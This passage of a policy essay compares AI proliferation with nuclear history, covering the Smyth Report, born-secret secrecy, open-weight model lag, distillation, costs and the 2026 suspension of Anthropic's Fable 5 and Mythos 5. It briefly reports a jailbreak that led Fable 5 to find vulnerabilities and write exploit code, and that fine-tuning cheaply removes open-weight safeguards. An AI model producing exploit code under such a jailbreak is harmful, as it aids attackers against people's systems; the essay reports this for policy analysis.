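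Hiroshima also changed what other governments knew about a bomb's cost and how much they valued having one. When President Truman announced the bombing, he put the cost at two billion dollars, which gave them a rough price. A bomb was also worth more to Stalin once the United States had one and had used it. Ord attributes the Soviet crash programme of August 1945 to the proof that a bomb was feasible, but fear of an American monopoly would have pushed Stalin the same way, and we can't tell the two motives apart from the timing.

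Once the United States used the bomb, no security measure could have kept secret that such a weapon was possible. AI companies reveal that a capability is possible even sooner, because they sell their models by advertising what they can do.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a long account of how it had made the bombs. Groves had commissioned it from Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Groves expected many of the project's scientists to return to their universities, and he knew he could not keep them from talking altogether. The report made clear what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute them for revealing key secrets that the report left out.

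The Smyth Report described how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but it omitted central details of the plutonium bomb's design. Ord thinks it would have greatly helped many countries' programmes. It helped the Soviet Union less, because spies had already supplied most of its contents, though it did confirm reports that Soviet scientists had been unsure whether to trust.

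One sentence in the report's first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stall a reactor. The Americans had meant to leave this out, so they deleted the sentence from the second edition. Within months, Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and noticed the deletion. It was more useful to them than the sentence alone would have been, because it showed which of the report's many technical remarks the Americans considered sensitive.

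### The born-secret rule and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 extended secrecy to people who had never worked for the government. Its new category of "restricted data" covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Unlike most government secrets, restricted data is secret without an official deciding to classify it. Even a weapon design that a private citizen works out from library books is secret from the moment it exists, so people call such information "born secret". Under the act, passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

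The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. In 1954 Congress loosened the rules to let private companies build nuclear power stations, but it kept the born-secret principle, which is still law.

The main court test came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court to forbid *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had pieced the article together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate over nuclear weapons. American courts very rarely grant orders that forbid publication in advance, known as prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused one against newspapers that were printing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam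 War.

The magazine argued that Morland had used public information and that the First Amendment protected the article. The government replied that the article as a whole was restricted data even if its parts were public. Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also weighed the damage to free speech from wrongly stopping the magazine against the risk that wrongly allowing it to publish would contribute to a nuclear war.

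Warren's injunction lasted about six months. The case had attracted amateurs to the subject. One of them, a California programmer named Charles Hansen, described much of the same material in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No appeals court had ruled by then, so it remains unsettled whether the government can constitutionally use the born-secret rule against the press.

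The lawsuit had the same effect as the deletion from the Smyth Report. Few readers could have judged whether a freelance journalist had described the hydrogen bomb correctly, but the government's attempt to stop him from publishing suggested that he had come close.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s, American officials wanted to know how much protection the secrecy of bomb designs still provided. In May 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the analysts' term for whichever country would get the bomb next. Three young physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, were asked to use only public sources to design a bomb that would give a small country significant military power. They had recent doctorates and no experience with weapons. Pipkorn left early.

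The physicists had a library and computers but no access to classified information. When they wanted to test part of the design, they described the experiment in writing, and weapons specialists told them what the result would have been. They finished in April 1967 after about three person-years of work. The released summary report is heavily redacted, but it indicates that the laboratory's experts considered the design credible. Participants told journalists decades later that a bomb built from it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

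A real Nth country would have had a harder time. Its physicists could not have asked weapons specialists for the results of imaginary tests, and a failed test would have delayed them by months. The Livermore team also didn't have to obtain fissile material or build anything, the steps that had taken most of the time and money in every actual programme.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a few trained people could learn to design a bomb without stealing secrets. Building one was a separate problem, as the Soviet Union had found, and also required practical skills that workers could not learn from reports. Nonproliferation efforts could therefore continue after design secrecy had weakened, because governments could still control the fissile material.

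### Published methods and published weights

Much of the knowledge needed to build AI models is also public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and many developers of open-weight models describe their training methods in papers. Companies withhold details about their data and training, but a reader of the public papers is in much the same position as the Livermore physicists and may know how to train a frontier model but lack the chips to do it.

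Publishing a model's weights removes most of that obstacle, and the developer cannot recall them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Safeguards are also weaker in open-weight models. Klyman and Piliero note that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new data. Sometimes people don't need to remove them. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

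Open weights help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This reply is persuasive for organisations that patch software slowly, including many hospitals and local governments, but less so for a technology company with its own security staff.

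If the American government tried to stop a developer from publishing model weights, it would face the First Amendment question that the *Progressive* case left open. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Even a law that survived in court would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models.

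### How far open-weight models are behind

The time open-weight models take to match the frontier roughly measures how long a company can keep a capability to itself. The latest figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

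Other estimates of the lag are longer, especially for cyber abilities. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate index of cyber abilities and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the frontier had been six or seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

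| Source | What it compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Frontier scores, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | Best available | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

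The CAISI lags here show how much later GLM-5.2 was released than the closed models that CAISI considered similar to it. The rows use different tests, so the 93 days at the top don't prove that the lag has recently shrunk. The rows also compare only released models. But every estimate is under eight months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb. A closed model's developer can expect anyone to be able to download a model with similar abilities within months.

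### Distillation

Even if a company never publishes its model's weights, rivals can use the model's answers to train their own, which is called distillation. They still need chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and their model learns only the abilities that their questions bring out. But distillation saves them much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

A company can look for and close accounts that send a suspicious number of questions, as Anthropic did with the fraudulent accounts it reported in February 2026. Closing an account stops further copying but doesn't recover the answers a rival has already collected.

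### Staged release

Since a developer can delay the spread of an ability but probably not prevent it, the order in which people get access matters. In staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access later. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to write disinformation. It published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months. In August, two young researchers at Brown University published their own replication of the full model, which OpenAI did not release until November.

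The delay is more useful if someone uses it to strengthen defences. Anthropic took this approach in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners, who were to use its exceptional skill at finding software flaws to repair those flaws before attackers could exploit them. The US government intervened three days after release because of a dispute over Fable 5's safeguards.

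### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday, 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

On Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The R Street Institute, an American think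 tank, reports that it had done so by midnight.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and said other public models could find them too.

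Anthropic later reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

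The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether Kessler's bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler also said that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not needed to approve the letter, although they review ordinary export licences.

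Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved partners. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

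### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law was written mainly for things that cross borders. The Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, without public rule-making. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before June 2026, when, according to Rozenshtein, it first enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

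Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who handles the weights probably receives the technology, but a customer only types questions and receives answers, without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release.

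According to the essay, the department will probably reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a user can extract a model's abilities through its answers. The essay's good counterexample is that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. Distillation is similarly laborious, so it shouldn't make a chatbot's answers an export either.

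Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyber weapon. The Commerce letter, however, covered the models as a whole and did not specify any answers. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

Export rules also treat publication differently from the born-secret rule. The essay notes that export rules exempt widely disseminated software, whereas information about nuclear weapons can remain restricted data even after someone publishes it. A developer that publishes its model's weights may therefore put them beyond the reach of export law as well as its own control.

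### The framework for access before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers of these models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

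Critics think licensing arrived anyway. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce letter. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general release. OpenAI had agreed to the limited release, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's model. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

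The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But it objects to a president doing so in secret and without rules from Congress, because he could favour one company or political party over another. Anthropic similarly supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process based on technical facts.

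The administration finished the framework by August but has kept it secret. On 30 October it told a nonprofit, which had sued for the documents, that it would withhold all 60 pages it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The pages include a seven-page document, dated 31 July, that appears to be the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists basic facts the public still doesn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments. Groves published the Smyth Report so that scientists would know what they could say, but an AI developer outside the framework can't look up the limits the government has set.

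### Recalling a released model

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The June order still cut off public access to two models within hours, because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled or could shut customers out of. Those servers are a kind of chokepoint. Had Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, a letter three days later could not have withdrawn them.

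Even with a hosted model, shutting off access only stops future use. Customers kept the code and answers they had already received, and anyone who had used those three days for distillation kept the results. The order was also crude, because it was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans as well. Strict enforcement against staff could have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the flaw.

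The June recall also did not test whether a recall can prevent a disaster, because nobody showed that Fable 5 had given attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. A recall would be most valuable when one company's model has a dangerous ability that no other available model has. On the estimates above, an open-weight model would catch up within months, and a rival's closed model might do so sooner. That could still be enough time to repair the most important software, if the people repairing it kept their access. In June they lost access along with everyone else, and the first American organisations got Mythos 5 back only after two weeks.

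Repeated shutdowns would also change which models people choose. War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, warns that unpredictable pauses push companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. A customer that downloads an open-weight model to avoid another shutdown can also keep using it after any later recall. The voluntary framework does little about this because, according to The Next Web, it so far does not cover open-source models.

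## The scale of effort as a barrier to others

In 1945, a country with a design for an atomic bomb still needed fissile material, and making it required factories so large that most governments were unwilling to pay for them. High cost can keep others out even if nobody planned it as a means of control, but only until someone finds a cheaper way to get the same result. Developing frontier AI now costs far more than the Manhattan Project did, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing.

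### What the Manhattan Project cost

By Ord's count, the American programme spent $1.83 billion from the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945. It spent only about $15 million of that before Groves took charge in September 1942, and the next three years cost more than a hundred times as much. At its peak in 1944, the programme took about 0.4% of the country's GDP.

Most of the money went into plants, and two thirds of it into constructing facilities rather than running them.

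| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Materials, heavy water, aircraft and overheads | 12% |

Oak Ridge was so expensive partly because nobody knew which enrichment method would work, so the Americans built plants for several at once. The two largest, which used gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, each took about a quarter of the whole budget. Engineers realised only late in the war that the methods worked best at different stages of enrichment and could be linked in series.

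About 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project in June 1944, or one in every five hundred American workers. Conditions were bad and many people left, so some 500,000 worked on it at some point. Between 6,000 and 10,000 of them were scientists. Their work made up only about 8% of the cost, but Ord warns that this understates how hard it was. Money could buy more of what he calls "grind", such as construction and plant operation, but not many more first-rate physicists during the war, when radar and other projects needed them too.

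A country already at war could afford the Manhattan Project. It cost as much as the United States spent on the war in nine days, and a third as much as the army's tanks. In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that a bomb would be impossible without turning the United States into "one huge factory". When he later saw the project's plants, he joked that he had been right, though they employed only 0.2% of the workforce.

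### The British estimate of 1941

The first serious cost estimate was much too low. It came from the MAUD committee, the British group that reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The committee expected a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. The committee put the operating cost of each bomb at $1.4 million, but Ord calculates that it was about $97 million, 70 times as much.

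Some of the second error came from the amount of uranium. The MAUD committee thought a bomb needed 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and the Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times that, which was more than it needed. But even per kilogram, the estimate of operating costs was more than ten times too low. The committee predicted the explosion much better. It expected the energy of 3,600 tons of TNT, and the bomb released about 13,000, which is close after allowing for the extra uranium. The physicists understood the weapon fairly well four years ahead, but nobody had ever run the kind of factory needed to make it.

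This mistake probably helped the bomb get built, since a high cost deters a government only if the government knows about it before starting. The report persuaded people in Washington who might have hesitated over a price 40 times higher. Ord makes a similar point about the plutonium bomb, which worked only if explosives squeezed the plutonium inward from all sides at once. He thinks the Americans might have dropped plutonium altogether had they foreseen how difficult this would be.

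### Comparing the project with spending on AI

The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, or roughly $40 billion at 2026 prices. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina (2019) wrote that the whole world might invest that much in AI over several decades. Their estimate was as far off as the MAUD committee's. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about five times the cost of the Manhattan Project. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects these four companies and Oracle to spend over $800 billion for the year, compared with $97 billion in 2020.

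The comparison looks less extreme as a share of the economy or of the workforce.

| Yardstick | Manhattan Project in 1944 | AI in 2026 | AI as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at 2026 prices | About $20 billion | Over $800 billion | About 40 |
| Spending as a share of US GDP | 0.4% | About 2.5% | About 6 |
| Share of the US workforce | 0.2%, equal to about 330,000 workers today | Hundreds of thousands of jobs | Perhaps 1 or 2 |

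The job figure is vague. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by Goddard (2026) in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, says the construction boom is creating hundreds of thousands of jobs. The spending figure is too high for a strict comparison because the five companies also build abroad and not everything they build is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

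The measures give different results because they capture different things. Adjusting for inflation shows what the money would buy, but the economy has grown several times over since 1944, so the United States can now buy much more with the same effort. The share of GDP comes closer to measuring the sacrifice. Counting workers gives the lowest multiple because most AI money is spent on machines. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, much of which comes from factories abroad, whereas the Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of American construction workers.

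Share of GDP is the most useful of the three measures for judging whether size keeps others out, because it shows how large an economy a rival would need. By this measure AI is the larger effort, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will grow. He expects data centres and their power plants to take an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the railway or highway booms did. Over those eight years the total would be about 29% of one year's GDP, compared with 0.75% for the entire Manhattan Project. The projection depends on developers finishing a very large number of planned sites, some of which will probably be delayed or cancelled.

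These figures are for a whole industry, and a single model costs far less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run that produced GPT-4. The Manhattan Project's $40 billion would pay for perhaps a hundred such runs. One company's total spending falls between the cost of a single model and that of the industry. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion. At that rate, the company would spend about as much in a year as the Manhattan Project cost, although much of the money pays for serving customers.

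AI companies rarely disclose how many researchers they employ, so what they spend on wages is a better guide to the scale of their research effort. In 2024 Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing leading models. Scientific work accounted for 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Good researchers were scarce then and still are, but the wartime government could send physicists to Los Alamos, while AI companies bid against each other for researchers.

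### One project and an industry with customers

The Manhattan Project had one customer and one product, and it had succeeded once the test bomb exploded in New Mexico. AI spending has no such endpoint. A company may use the same data centre to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, so accountants can't say how much of the spending on it goes toward developing the most powerful AI.

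Customers also make high costs less of a deterrent to potential rivals. An AI company that comes second can still earn billions, whereas a government that lost the race for the bomb had nothing to sell. A newcomer can also rent computing capacity instead of building a data centre, an option that did not exist for uranium enrichment plants such as those at Oak Ridge. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that even the leading AI developers get much of their capacity through the big cloud companies, which have the credit to pay for it.

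But an industry also has to keep its investors. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so they will need more outside money. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter. If lenders lost confidence, the largest AI projects could shrink quickly, for reasons unrelated to safety. The developers would also lose some of their advantage over others, because AI chips age fast (Google writes off its servers over six years) and a company that stops buying them falls behind.

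### Being first, following and making copies

What a project costs depends heavily on whether someone has already done it.

The first developer of a technology has to pay for the approaches that fail. The Americans funded several enrichment methods and a plutonium programme because they could not tell which would produce a bomb in time. AI companies also spend most of their research budget on finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research.

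A follower can skip much of the leader's effort. In the American programme, the uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb, so a country that knew plutonium would work could aim to spend roughly a quarter of the total. The Soviet Union, Britain and France all used plutonium in their first bombs. Building one was still a huge undertaking, and the Soviet programme relied on a great deal of prison labour. In AI, Epoch thinks a competitor that learns what works from the leaders could get the same results for a fraction of their cost. DeepSeek, for example, put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at under $6 million. That figure left out the company's earlier experiments and the price of its chips, so a newcomer starting from nothing would have needed more.

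Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in the cost of another copy. Each additional uranium bomb cost $97 million, about 5% of the cost of the whole American programme, and anyone who wanted one needed a plant to make the uranium. Another copy of an AI model is a file, so a company or government that only wants to use the model does not have to repeat any of the work that went into it. Running a model still takes chips, and the newest models can be expensive to run. Fitzgerald reports that Meta says this of its Muse model. AI Frontiers adds that companies want to make their models widely available to earn back what they spent.

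The size of the effort therefore kept other countries from having atomic bombs, at least for some years. In AI, it mostly limits who can develop a model first. It keeps others from having a finished model only if the developer keeps the weights secure and decides not to sell access.

### The gas centrifuge

Even for the bomb, the barrier depended on the method. To enrich uranium in a gas centrifuge, engineers turn it into a gas and spin it in a tall cylinder at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift outward, leaving gas near the middle with a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235. The engineers feed this gas into the next centrifuge and repeat the process through a long chain of machines.

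American, British and Soviet teams all tried centrifuges during the war but gave up because of mechanical trouble. Small postwar teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got them to work. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer held by the Soviet Union after the war, helped develop the Soviet machine and then rebuilt it at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. Ord, drawing on R. Scott Kemp's *The End of Manhattan* (2012), writes that the improvements were minor and used existing engineering. The cylinder balanced on a needle, with a loose bearing that absorbed vibration, and electromagnets held it up and spun it. The improved centrifuge was about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams could have built it, but they settled on a basic design too early and only adjusted its details.

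A country could now enrich uranium without anything like Oak Ridge. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which had a much smaller economy than any of the first five nuclear powers. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The cheaper method could still be difficult. Libya bought designs and parts, but had only a few machines running when it gave up the programme in 2003.

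The Manhattan Project's plants were huge because of the methods its engineers chose under pressure, not because a bomb required plants that large. Building one by 1945 cost $1.83 billion. Finding a cheaper method took more than a decade, which gave governments time to set up other controls.

### The falling cost of a fixed AI capability

In AI the cost falls steadily instead of in one jump. This is mainly because chips improve, so a dollar buys more computation, and because researchers find ways to get the same performance from less of it. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis that Ho also worked on, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is roughly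 a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

Multiplied together, the two cut the cost by a factor of about 3.7 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $400 million to train today would cost about $30 million in two years and $8 million in three. The cost of matching one older model, GPT-2, has fallen more slowly. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73. He put the original cost in 2019 at about $43,000, which means the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. Neither figure includes the experiments needed to find the cheaper method, but a follower can read about many of those for free.

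The cost of running models is also falling. Fitzgerald quotes Meta's forecast that it will make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta has an incentive to tell its investors this, so the forecast is better treated as a target than as evidence.

Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, the cost of the largest training run has risen about tenfold. Over the same period, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen to well under a million dollars if it dropped by a factor of 3.7 a year. A government that relies on cost to limit who can train AI models can therefore expect it to keep most of the world from the newest abilities, but many more organisations will be able to afford each of those abilities a few years later.

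How much falling costs matter depends on the danger. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, as AI Frontiers points out, so a cheap way to make a 1945 bomb is as worrying now as it was then. AI's strategic value is more a matter of degree. A hacker with a three-year-old model may achieve little against a company that uses a current one to find and fix its software flaws. But if a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, someone else having a better model doesn't remove that ability, and falling costs will eventually make it affordable to people who could never have paid for it at first. For dangers of this kind, the high cost of frontier models allows a few years to prepare.

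### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want governments to deliberately fund an AI effort too large for any rival to match. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AI. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he describes such a project as close to inevitable. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar project the top recommendation of its report to Congress, with the goal of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The energy secretary's remark about "Manhattan Project 2" followed three months later.

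The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the closest the US government has come to a Manhattan Project for AI. The order likened it to the Manhattan Project, but it is a programme for using AI in science. According to the commentary site CAFE, the government builds a central AI platform, chooses companies as partners and gives them access to federal data and facilities. It decides who owns the results only after forming the partnerships. A critic in the South China Morning Post argued that Washington owned the original project but would only be a "tenant" of technology companies in this one. The description is fair, since the government has no frontier model of its own.

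Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a full national project could buy. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's chips and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak, about $122 billion a year in 2025, or the Apollo moon programme, about $244 billion. They calculated that with three years of spending at the Apollo rate, 80% of it on hardware, a 100-day training run using 40% of the chips' capacity would perform about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, several thousand times as many as GPT-4 needed. A second method, based on chip sales, gave a somewhat higher figure. Their final estimate was a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend at the time. They thought the government could find the 7.4 gigawatts of electricity the run would need, which is more than New York City uses on average.

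Private spending has since overtaken the amount in this plan. The five companies' $800 billion for 2026 is more than three times the Apollo figure, so a government project on the historical scale would add relatively little money. It would mainly help by pooling the chips. Berg and Ho estimated that this would give the largest project four or five times as much compute as before and move progress forward by about a year, even without new money.

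Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, doubted that a crash programme suits AI. They argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because physicists had done the hard science before it began and the remaining problem was clear. The project also had an unusual number of experts in one place, almost unlimited money, and staff who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In 2019 they saw none of these conditions in AI.

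Part of Martin and Halina's argument is out of date. Funding is no longer scarce, and developers did not need a theory of intelligence before spending it. From about 2020, they found that models improved fairly predictably with more compute and data, which gave them a reason to spend billions on both. But Martin and Halina were right that nobody agrees on how to tell when AGI has been reached, whereas everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the test in New Mexico that the bomb worked. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, also objects that AI has no clear endpoint like a bomb or a moon landing. Without one, a government trying to stay ahead would have to keep paying and would find it hard to say when it could stop.

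Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and governments regulated later. This fits how AI spreads through an economy much better than the comparison with nuclear weapons does. It is less helpful for deciding what to do about a single model with a dangerous ability, because someone could steal a copy of the model, which isn't a risk with a grid.

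Gibbons also thinks the Manhattan Project comparison leads to bad policy, in her case because a crash programme would leave the US government less time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The strongest reply is that a national project could create that time. If pooling the chips really put the project a year ahead, its leaders could use some of that year to work on safety, which is hard for companies separated by only a few months. But they would have to be willing to slow down while they were ahead, and the commission recommended the project as a way to win a race.

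## Control of scarce inputs such as uranium and computer chips

High costs don't stop a rich rival from developing a technology, so a government that wants to stop one has to control something the rival needs and can't easily make. To limit the spread of nuclear weapons, the United States and Britain first tried to control uranium ore, and governments later concentrated on fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium). The closest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which the United States has been trying to keep from China since 2022.

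### The uranium ore monopoly

According to Ord, each American uranium bomb required about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and the plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes to make several bombs. The best source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Some of its ore was about 65% uranium oxide, while ore mined elsewhere often contained less than 1%. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up a joint agency to buy uranium abroad, and by the end of the war their two countries controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore.

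Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and a country without rich ore can mine poor ore if its government will pay for it. If the rock is 0.1% uranium, getting the 10 tonnes of uranium needed for one early bomb means mining about 10,000 tonnes of rock, which an ordinary mine can easily do. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had no good ore, but it mined deposits in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, partly with forced labour. The monopoly gave other countries a reason to look for uranium, and within about a decade Canada, South Africa and Australia were producing it.

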